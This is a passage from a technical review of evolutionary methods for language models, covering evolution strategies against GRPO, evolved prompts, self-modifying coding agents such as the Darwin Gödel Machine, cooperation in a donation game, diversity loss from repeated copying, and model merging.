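|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (harder mathematics) | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

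GRPO always did better than evolution strategies with one attempt and worse with 32. But the differences from the base model are often tiny. On the seven-billion-weight Qwen model, evolution strategies made very little difference, and single-attempt accuracy fell slightly even on GSM8K, the training task.

Some of the benchmarks also make pass@32 hard to interpret. GPQA, a set of science questions, has four options per question, so a model that guesses at random has a 99.99% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 32 attempts. A training method can raise pass@32 on such a test just by making the answers more varied. CSQA, a commonsense test with five options, has the same problem. Without these two benchmarks, evolution strategies still lead GRPO by about 1 to 2.7 points on the three models trained on GSM8K, so guessing doesn't explain the whole difference. Three of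 the four tests of harder mathematics are so small that the gap at pass@32 on each is a single problem.

Ba and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a varied population could solve more problems. Suppose two offspring solve a problem with probabilities of 10% and 50%. If each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. If a single model with the average probability, 30%, tries twice, the chance is 51%. But evolution strategies return a single model, the parent, which keeps this advantage only under further assumptions about how closely its success rates follow those of the better offspring.

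Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, another Cognizant study, report larger differences. They trained six Qwen models on GSM8K with both methods, and evolution strategies typically overtook reinforcement learning at just two attempts. They also trained models with up to 32 billion weights on harder mathematics and compared them with reinforcement-learning models that other groups had published. For a seven-billion-weight mathematics model, they counted the problems that each method gained or lost relative to the base model:

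| Test | Evolution strategies, gained | Evolution strategies, lost | Reinforcement learning, gained | Reinforcement learning, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Altogether, evolution strategies lost 24 problems and reinforcement learning lost 106. A problem that a model solves very rarely can count as gained or lost by chance, but that affects both methods and is unlikely to produce such a large gap. A bigger concern is that the published models come from different teams, which used their own training settings. The GSM8K experiments are a fairer comparison because Hayes and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and they show a difference in the same direction.

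The wider coverage may be useful even without a verifier to pick out the right answer. When Hayes and colleagues took the most common answer from many attempts on the harder mathematics tests, evolution strategies overtook reinforcement learning as the number of attempts grew. On two of the three tests, voting with the reinforcement-learning model did worse than voting with the base model. When the reinforcement-learning model failed a problem the base model could solve, it often gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, which voting can't correct.

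### Drift and forgetting

The noise that averaging leaves behind accumulates in the parent's weights. If its direction is random in each generation, then after T generations the parent should have moved a distance of about

α√(dT / N)

For the four-billion-weight model that Hoy and colleagues trained, with α = 0.00075 and 30 offspring, this predicts a distance of 87 after 100 generations and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, and almost all of that movement is a random walk. GRPO moved the same model by 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth, so evolution strategies moved it roughly 90 times as far.

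Most of the drift seems harmless to the task. Hoy and colleagues found no sharp drop in accuracy along the straight line between the weights from evolution strategies and those from GRPO, so an average of the two models still works. Ba and colleagues measured drift about 40 times as large as GRPO's. They set most of the small weight changes back to zero, and accuracy on the target task stayed about the same until they had removed nearly all the changes.

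Researchers disagree about whether drift damages other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that evolution strategies caused significant forgetting of earlier abilities, which they attribute to the large and widespread weight changes. Hoy and colleagues trained on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 generations each for evolution strategies. The resulting model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 77.5 to 73.8, while the GRPO-trained model's rose to 78.3. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3, but the test has only about 540 prompts, so chance could explain both changes. With 300 generations per task, evolution strategies also clearly damaged performance on the earlier tasks.

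Ba and colleagues found little forgetting on their held-out tasks and argue that the earlier results come from overfitting to small training sets. That would fit Hoy and colleagues' experiment, which used 200 questions per task. But Ba and colleagues trained on one task at a time, and they rely partly on pass@32, which can rise just because answers become more varied. With a single attempt, their seven-billion-weight Qwen model lost about half a point on average over the five held-out tasks, while it gained almost a point when trained with GRPO.

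The random-walk formula suggests that extra generations add noise without adding skill once the parent has stopped improving, because drift keeps growing with the square root of the number of generations, T. More offspring would slow the drift, but halving the distance takes four times as many. Hoy and colleagues instead stopped after 100 generations, which needs less compute but lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 8.4 points, depending on the task.

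## Selecting prompts and agents whose model weights stay fixed

Some schemes select only the prompts or agent programs around a model and never change its weights, so drift and forgetting can't happen.

A random change to a program usually breaks it, so these schemes use a language model to write each mutation. The model can first read the parent and sometimes a record of the parent's mistakes. This probably makes good offspring more common, but, like fine-tuning between rounds, it could raise scores even without selection. In the Price equation, the transmission term may therefore be positive.

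### Evolving prompts

EvoPrompt starts with prompts written by people, has a model cross and mutate them, and scores prompts on a development set. *Synergies with Generative AI* reports a test on 22 tasks from the reasoning benchmark BBH, with GPT-3.5 giving the answers. The genetic algorithm improved on a baseline of "Let's think step by step" with three worked examples by 2.5% on average and by up to 15% on a single task. A second version, which builds new prompts from the differences between existing ones, improved on it by 3.5% on average. The development questions came from the test set, so these gains may be too high if the final scores include those questions.

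Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions for making mutations. Each variant combines a task prompt, which goes in front of the question, with a mutation prompt such as "Change this instruction to make it more fun". It scores two variants on a batch of training questions and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Some mutations rewrite the mutation prompt, and a mutation prompt that tends to produce good task prompts can spread along with them.

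Promptbreeder's evolved prompts reached 89% accuracy on ETHOS, a hate speech recognition test, while a prompt designed by hand reached 80%. But this compares the best of many evolved prompts with a single hand-designed one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Mutation can change much more in an agent program than in a prompt. An agent that writes software can also make these changes to its own program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical system that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with benchmark scores.

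Their scheme starts with one simple coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, which can only overwrite a whole file at once. Each of 80 iterations then produces one new agent:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, which holds the first agent and all its working descendants.
2. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement to the agent, written as a request to a software engineer.
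3. Have the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the offspring.
4. Test the offspring on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
5. Add the offspring to the archive if it can still edit code, whatever its score.

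Since the archive never discards a working agent, selection acts only through the choice of parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here *a* is the agent's score as a fraction, and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those with few working offspring. If neither agent has offspring, the product is 0.5 for an agent with a score of 50% and 0.047 for one with a score of 20%, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be chosen. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its product falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

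The best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the first agent. OpenHands, a coding agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The second benchmark was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, with a cheaper OpenAI model, o3-mini, solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was about 30% smaller on the full benchmark, as expected when a method picks the best of many agents using so few tasks. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on new tasks alone may be smaller still.

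### What changed when the model didn't

The successful mutations were mostly ordinary software improvements. One let the editing tool show selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Another made the agent try again, up to three times, if it had changed nothing or only test files. Others had the agent make several attempts at a task and a model pick the best. Some of the gain therefore comes from more computation per task, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run. None of these changes alters what the model can do in a single call.

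Because the model is a replaceable part, an experimenter can put a different one into the evolved agent. The results depend heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model in the agent | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in evolution) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
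| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in evolution) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the gains on Polyglot were just over one point and could be due to chance. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the first agent raised its Polyglot score to 32.0%, higher than the score o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of evolution. The evolved program may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models don't share.

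The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the one evolved on Polyglot. Luck on the SWE-bench tasks can't explain that result, so most of the Polyglot gain probably came from changes that help with programming in general. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The o1 model saw the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, so it could have passed on solutions to particular tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The transfer between benchmarks also makes leaked solutions unlikely to explain most of the gain.

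### The archive and self-modification

Two ablations each remove one part of the scheme. In the first, the original agent makes all the changes, so later agents can get better at programming tasks but play no part in producing their offspring. In the second there is no archive, and each new agent comes from the latest one that still works. A third version keeps the scheme's other parts but always chooses the highest scorer as the parent. These are the best scores, with Polyglot measured on the selection tasks:

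| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full scheme | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes all changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

About 60% of the gain on both benchmarks remained when the original agent made all the changes. Self-modification can therefore account for at most about 40% of the gain. The rest needed only a fixed agent to make the changes and a way to choose among the modified agents. A similar comparison for AIDE² was inconclusive.

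Self-modification may have helped by making failed edits less common. In the full scheme, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the ablation, where the original agent made the changes. This difference also affects the comparison, because an agent that fails the first ten tasks gets no further testing. Out of 80 new agents, the full scheme had about 41 working ones to choose from and the ablation about 26. The full scheme also cost more than twice as much as an ablation run, which cost about $10,000. Running the ablation for longer, at the same cost as the full scheme, would show how much of the gap is due to self-modification.

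The version without an archive replaces the current agent with the new one even if the new one scores much lower, so scores have no effect on which agent continues. This makes it the closest of the three to a control without selection. Its failure shows that a single chain of model-written changes doesn't improve without selection, at least over 80 steps. But it also discards the other branches, so it can't show whether an archive with randomly chosen parents would have done better.

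The version that always builds on the highest scorer is closest to copying the winner. It did better than the version with no archive but finished about ten points behind the full scheme on SWE-bench and eight behind on Polyglot. A lucky score can stall such a search, because the agent that got it remains the only parent. The winning lineage in the SWE-bench run also included two agents that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that always chose the best agent would not have built on them, although with about 60 test tasks, one or both drops may have been noise.

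Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the full scheme three times on Polyglot and averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Ordinary variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap on that benchmark. They report a single run on SWE-bench.

The agents could not change the rules for storing agents and choosing parents. Later systems such as Hyperagents also make the procedure for producing modifications editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The same kind of search can also evolve programs for an outside problem. ASI-Evolve does this, and New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes it as a general system for research tasks such as drug discovery.

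### Choosing parents by their descendants

Selection helps only if good parents tend to have good offspring, as Altenberg showed for genetic algorithms in general. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this for coding agents and found that an agent's own score was only weakly related to the scores its descendants later reached.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores each agent by the results of its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose every agent is tested on 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30, and its two offspring solve 20 and 22. Agent B solves only 24, but its offspring solve 30 and 33. A's own score is higher, at 50% against 40%, but its clade succeeds in 72 of 180 attempts, or 40%, while B's succeeds in 87 of 180, or 48%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore tend to choose B over A as the next parent.

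To choose a parent, the scheme draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its clade's results make plausible, and takes the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few tests has a wide range, so it is occasionally chosen. The draws follow the evidence more closely as the budget runs out.

Wang and colleagues measured how well different scores predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. They compared their method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an earlier system that makes the best agent so far responsible for the next change, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it. The weighted figures give more influence to agents with more tests:

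| Method | What it uses to judge a parent | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade's success rate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

When calculating the clade's success rate, Wang and colleagues left out the whole branch containing the descendant to be predicted, because including that descendant would have given the measure an unfair advantage. An agent's own score still correlates positively with its descendants' best result, so selecting on it has some use. But on SWE-bench, the correlation of 0.29 to 0.44 accounts for only 8% to 19% of the variation in that result.

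Part of the clade's advantage may come from resting on more tests. A score on a few tasks is noisy, and noise lowers its correlation with the descendants' scores, even if a perfectly measured score would predict them well. The number of descendants also matters, because the best of 20 usually scores higher than the best of two. If a scheme gives more offspring to the agents it rates highly, their best descendants will tend to score higher for that reason alone. The correlations therefore don't show that skill at improving agents is separate from skill at programming.

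In the comparison of complete schemes, each method started from the same agent and had up to 800 task evaluations. GPT-5 wrote the changes for SWE-bench and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks, while two Qwen models did the same jobs for Polyglot. The SWE-bench test used 60 tasks:

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0 | 20.3 |
| SICA | 50.0 | 25.4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 27.1 |
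| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 30.5 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is also an independent rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine with newer models, and the evolved agent again beat the initial agent. The gains were smaller than in the original experiment, but the initial agent was stronger and the budget was probably smaller.

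Wang and colleagues report larger savings in time. On SWE-bench, their scheme used 517 allocated processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it used 347, compared with 2,385. Much of the saving probably comes from running changes and tests in parallel without waiting for the slowest, which is unrelated to how the scheme chooses parents.

The budgets weren't fully equal either, because they counted task evaluations but not the work of writing new agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds an agent whenever the number of evaluations so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. At 800 evaluations, this allows about 55 agents, with an average of 15 evaluations each. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's usual 60 evaluations per working agent, the same budget would cover only about 13 agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine may have done better because it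 tried more agents and stopped testing the bad ones early. The comparison changes both the testing rule and the choice of parents, so it can't separate their effects.

A larger run, which used 8,000 evaluations and selected on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that played no part in the search. The first agent solved 34.8% of them and the evolved one 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points, or about two thirds of the gain on the selection tasks. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

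### Passing on strategies in a donation game

The agents in these experiments work alone, so one agent's score doesn't depend on the rest of the population. But in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents play a game in which each agent's success depends on how the others behave.

Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents form random pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give. The other receives double that amount. Everyone ends up with more if everyone gives generously, but an individual gains by keeping what it receives. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so generosity benefits the giver only if others find out about it. Each donor therefore sees what the recipient gave in the previous round and how the agent it gave to had behaved before that, going back up to three rounds.

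Before the first round, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents keep their strategies in the next generation, and six new agents replace the others. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own modified versions. This is truncation selection at 50%, with a language model as the mutation step. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, for ten generations each time.

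Average wealth grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only three of its five runs developed strong cooperation. With GPT-4o, wealth fell slightly in all five. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash were mixed, and several runs improved at first and then collapsed. The starting population also seems to have mattered. In the three cooperative Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

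Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce another agent's. With this option, more of the Claude runs developed cooperation, while Gemini agents used the punishment in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources. The same selection rule therefore had opposite effects depending on which model wrote and followed the strategies.

The growth in cooperation could come from selection or from how new agents rewrite the strategies they read. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that did not survive, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. This suggests that selection contributed, though Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often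 less generous. Such a bias could change the population even if the survivors were chosen at random, and the experiment had no control to rule this out.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added such a control and used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its task was arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether newer models cooperate more in the donation game. In each of 25 rounds, twenty agents that differed only in their prompts each answered one question, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

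Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every correct answer. In one market it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, so three wrong answers in a row at the start made it bankrupt. A second market had no fines but charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, and its prompt was a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The random-copy control removed two agents per round at random and also chose at random which agents' prompts to rewrite. The model that rewrote the prompts received no information about the markets, only an instruction to vary the text.

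Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times and got these averages:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Random copying | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |

Selection affected both accuracy and answer length. Accuracy ended 27 points higher with fines than with random copying, a statistically significant difference. The charge per token halved the length of the answers, while random copying made them longer on average.

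But accuracy also rose by 29 points with random copying, about half as much as with selection. That rise wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so it may be partly chance. If it is real, the rewriting model tends to produce prompts that encourage longer and more careful answers, even when nobody asks for them. The random-copying control may exaggerate this bias because it rewrote prompts more often, replacing two agents per round while the market with fines replaced 0.74 on average.

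All the agents used the same model throughout, so the difference between 94% and 10% comes entirely from their prompts. The late prompts included instructions such as "Work through each problem step by step" with fines, and "You are a silent calculator" with a charge per token. The model could already write out its working, and selection favored prompts that made it do so or skip it.

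## What repeated copying does to a population over generations

When a scheme replaces one variant with a copy of another, the population loses any ability that only the replaced variant had. A single loss may not matter, since the replaced variant usually scored worse. But the losses add up over many generations, and some would happen by chance even if the scheme didn't use scores.

### How chance removes variety

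A common measure of variety is the probability that two random draws from a population differ. If pᵢ is the share of type i, this is

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

For four different models, H is 0.75. When truncation selection replaces the bottom two with copies of the top two, H drops to 0.5, and a second round brings it to zero. If each place is instead filled with a copy of a randomly chosen model, any two places have a one-in-four chance of copying the same model, so H falls by a quarter per round on average, to 0.56 and then 0.42. Random copying reduces H more slowly, but without new variants it also ends with four identical models.

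Gilestro applies the same arithmetic, which biologists call genetic drift, to the contents of a single model. In his simulation, a child learns from n samples of its parent's output and then produces each item exactly as often as it appeared in those samples. An item can be a fact, an ability or a way of behaving. Two random draws from the child go back to the same sample with probability 1/n, and in that case they are identical. Otherwise they are two independent outputs of the parent. After t generations, the expected diversity is therefore

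E[H_t] = H₀ (1 − 1/n)^t

Suppose a model solves a kind of problem by two methods, each half the time, so its initial diversity H₀ is 0.5. If each child learns from 10 samples, the expected diversity is 0.45 after one generation and 0.17 after ten. With 200 samples, the expected diversity is 0.48 after ten generations and 0.30 after a hundred.

H mostly reflects common items, so it may barely change when rare ones are lost. An item that makes up 1% of the parent's output has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, while H falls by only 1% on average. In this model, a lineage that has lost an item can't get it back by further copying.

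Pooling the output of several parents does little to preserve rare abilities. Suppose one parent in four has an ability that appears in 1% of its output, and a child learns from 20 samples. The ability reaches the child 4.6% of the time if the samples come from one randomly chosen parent, and 4.9% of the time if they come from all four equally. The pool is more likely than a single parent to contain the ability, but the ability appears in a smaller share of the pool's output. Gilestro proves that these two effects cancel for very rare items.

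Schemes that copy weight files avoid this loss within a model, because each copy is exact. They can still lose whole variants, in which case the population size replaces n. A population of ten models, refilled each generation by copying members at random, would keep 35% of its diversity after ten generations if nothing created new variants.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the drift calculation on real text. One experiment used a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first generation learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks produced by the one before. After 12 generations, the training text contained 20% of the original rare words, as the drift calculation predicted. The prediction was within three percentage points of the result in every version of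 this experiment.

OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Every generation restarted from the same pretrained weights, which probably resupplied words that had disappeared from the text. Gilestro also found that trained networks depart from pure drift. His text-like sequence generators lost variety more slowly than drift would predict, while an image generator lost it faster, going from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within fifteen generations.

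Le then added selection by filtering the simple model's output before the next generation learned from it. Keeping a random half left 20% of the rare words, while keeping the output that looked most plausible compared with a held-back part of the book left 2%. A filter based on the model's own probabilities left 24%, and one that favoured rare words left 56%, so the effect of selection on variety depends on what it rewards. Although the filter that favoured rare words preserved the most variety, it produced a model that was worse at predicting human text than the one from the random half.

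### Why the number of real examples matters

Adding real data to each generation's training set counteracts drift. In Gilestro's simulation, the diversity a lineage keeps in the long run depends on how many verified real examples are added per generation, and hardly at all on their share of the training set.

Suppose a child learns from n samples of its parent's output and a much smaller number, m, of real examples. Two draws from the child go back to the same sample about once in n times, which lowers the diversity by H/n. About 2m times in n, at least one of the draws is a new real example, which pulls H towards the real data's diversity, H*. This adds about (2m/n)(H* − H). A larger n weakens both effects equally, so it cancels when they balance:

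H ≈ H* × 2m / (2m + 1)

Including one real example in each generation's training data preserves two thirds of the original diversity, and including ten preserves 95%. These fractions are the same whether the child model also learns from two hundred inherited samples or two million.

The training set's size still determines how quickly a lineage reaches this level. With 200 inherited samples and ten real ones, it gets most of the way in about ten generations. With two million inherited samples and ten real ones, that would take about 100,000 generations. Over ten generations, a lineage that large would lose almost nothing even without real data. The formula therefore describes the long run, while most experiments on language models last only a few generations.

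Ten real examples also do little to preserve rare abilities. An item with frequency p appears among m real examples with probability 1 − e^(−mp). If it occurs once in 10,000 examples, ten real examples include it 0.1% of the time, and even 10,000 include it only 63% of the time. Choosing relevant examples helps. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics, spending all the real data on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%.

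Le's results fit the claim that preserving rare items takes more real data. Replacing 10% of the training text with fresh human text preserved 49% of the rare words, and replacing half preserved 86%. But the total amount of text stayed the same, so the number and the share of real examples rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Six generations of merging

Gilestro also ran a population of real language models. Three lineages started from the same frozen Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and each stored what it learned in an adapter. In every generation, each lineage learned one of six skills: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering science questions, completing everyday descriptions, finding answers in a passage, answering yes/no questions, or working out what a pronoun refers to. The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so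 their abilities differed early on, but all had learned the same six by the end.

A child continued training its parent's adapter on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 examples of earlier skills, which limited forgetting. Depending on the rule being tested, it could then merge with another adapter. The scheme tried three mixing proportions (50/50, 30/70 and 70/30) and chose between them on 20 validation questions per skill. The final test used 60 other questions per skill. Gilestro ran each rule with three random seeds and got these average accuracies over all six skills after the last generation:

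| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Train one model alone on all six skills | 0.80 |

The published curves follow the best of the three lineages in each run, so a typical lineage may have done somewhat worse.

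The lineages that had to merge every time matched the unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. They also forgot skills they had trained on, scoring 0.24 on those by the end. Merging only when it helped gave an early lead over never merging (0.68 against 0.60), but the lead disappeared. This rule rejected 44% of the proposed merges at first and all of them in the last generation. Stopping merges at a fixed early point gave the same result, so the rule seems to have helped by stopping the merging rather than by picking especially good merges.

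A conflict between answer formats may have caused the collapse. Two of the skills require a choice between two options, but the answers are "yes" or "no" for one and "1" or "2" for the other. Gilestro reran the experiment twice, first with this pair at the beginning for every lineage and then with it at the end. Forced merging collapsed both times, to 0.28 and 0.39. When the pair came last, the collapse began before the conflicting skills were introduced. Conflicts may make each merge more harmful, but they don't explain the timing. The remaining possible causes are the length of training and the number of skills in each adapter, which always rose together in these experiments.

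No lineage in these runs replaced another, so the collapse isn't evidence against copying winners. In the forced version, even the smallest contribution from the partner was 30% of the weights, and a damaged result still became the next parent.

### Copying the best lineage over the worst

Gilestro then added truncation selection. After every generation, a copy of the highest-scoring lineage replaced the lowest-scoring one, and the copy continued with the replaced lineage's order of skills.

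| Rule | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 | 0.793 |

Selection raised the population's mean early on, but the final scores were about the same as without it. The differences of 0.8 and 0.1 points could easily be due to chance, since one lineage's score on 360 test questions has a standard error of about two points. Merging's initial lead was also as large as it had been without selection, and it was gone by the fifth generation.

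This is one of the few direct tests of copying in a population of language models, but the setup left selection little to improve. Every lineage followed a course that covered all six skills, and a single model trained on the same course reached 0.80. That score is probably close to the limit for one adapter of this size, so all the lineages were approaching the same limit. Copying could help a weak lineage reach it sooner but not exceed it.

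A harder test would make success depend partly on luck, so that some lineages find a useful skill and others don't. Population-based training is closer to this, and there copying helped most when bad settings made some variants collapse. Gilestro's unmerged lineages didn't collapse, so selection had no failed lineages to replace. With only three lineages, it also had very few variants to choose from. The result is good evidence only that copying adds little when every lineage can learn everything by itself.

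### When variants score each other on agreement

Selection by score needs some outside check on the answers. To examine what happens without one, Gilestro simulated 60 agents, each with 12 inherited traits whose value depended on the other traits. An agent's fitness was

g × true fitness + (1 − g) × agreement with the population

With g at zero, selection rewarded only agreement. After 80 generations, the agents had settled on the same wrong answer, and their true fitness was far below that of a population selected partly on the truth.

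As Gilestro acknowledges, this failure is built into the scoring, because a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The score also contains no information about which combination of traits is best, so the agents could only have agreed on it by luck. Two other versions of the simulation are more informative because their failures weren't built into the scoring. In one version, which had no recombination, the population got stuck on mediocre solutions, and in the other, which had no protection for unusual agents, it settled too early on a worse answer. However, Gilestro didn't vary the mutation and selection settings that determine the size of these two failures.

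For real language models, agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, because the most common answer often is. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, studied a training method called TTRL, which has a model answer a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct and reinforces it. TTRL selects among one model's answers, so no model copies another, but it can narrow the range of answers in a similar way, as copying can.

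They trained a Qwen model with four billion weights on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without giving it the solutions. Its single-attempt accuracy on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but its pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two final figures are equal, so the model solved five of the problems practically every time and the other 25 never. On the 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, pass@16 fell from 30.0% to 18.5% and single-attempt accuracy didn't improve.

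Zhou and colleagues' method, EVOL-RL, still reinforces the majority answer, but it rewards unusual reasoning more among responses that reach that answer and penalizes it less among those that don't. On the 2025 problems, it reached 17.1% with one attempt and 42.0% with 16. Without the reward for unusual reasoning, it still reached 37.4% with 16 attempts, so most of the improvement over TTRL probably came from two other changes, which discourage overly predictable wording and let rare, highly rewarded answers become more common faster.

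### Niches

Genetic algorithms have several established ways of preserving variety. Crowding makes a new variant compete only against similar ones. Fitness sharing makes similar variants divide their reward, so each one gets less as its type becomes more common. With both methods, the designer usually has to decide what counts as similar.

M2N2, the merging scheme in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, avoids that decision by making variants compete for points on test questions. In the simplest case, each question is worth one point, split equally among the variants that answer it correctly. Suppose 14 of 15 variants solve the same 60 questions, and the last solves 50 of those plus three that no other variant solves. If each variant got one point per correct answer, the last would lose, 53 to 60. With sharing, it gets about 6.3 points and the others about 4 each, so it survives.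 When pairing models to merge, M2N2 favours a second parent that does well where the first does badly.

The Sakana AI team merged a mathematics specialist and a web-shopping specialist, both with seven billion weights. Each search method had 1,000 evaluations, and the scores are averages of three runs:

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
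| Shopping specialist | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.72 | 83.57 | 60.14 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |

The ordinary genetic algorithm quickly filled its population with near-copies of one solution. MAP-Elites keeps the best variant of each predefined type, but this reserved places for types that performed badly. M2N2 lost only 0.45 points without its rule for choosing the second parent, so most of its lead over the genetic algorithm must come from something else, probably the competition for questions. M2N2's merging method also contributed, since the mean fell to 61.15 when the team fixed the merge boundaries.

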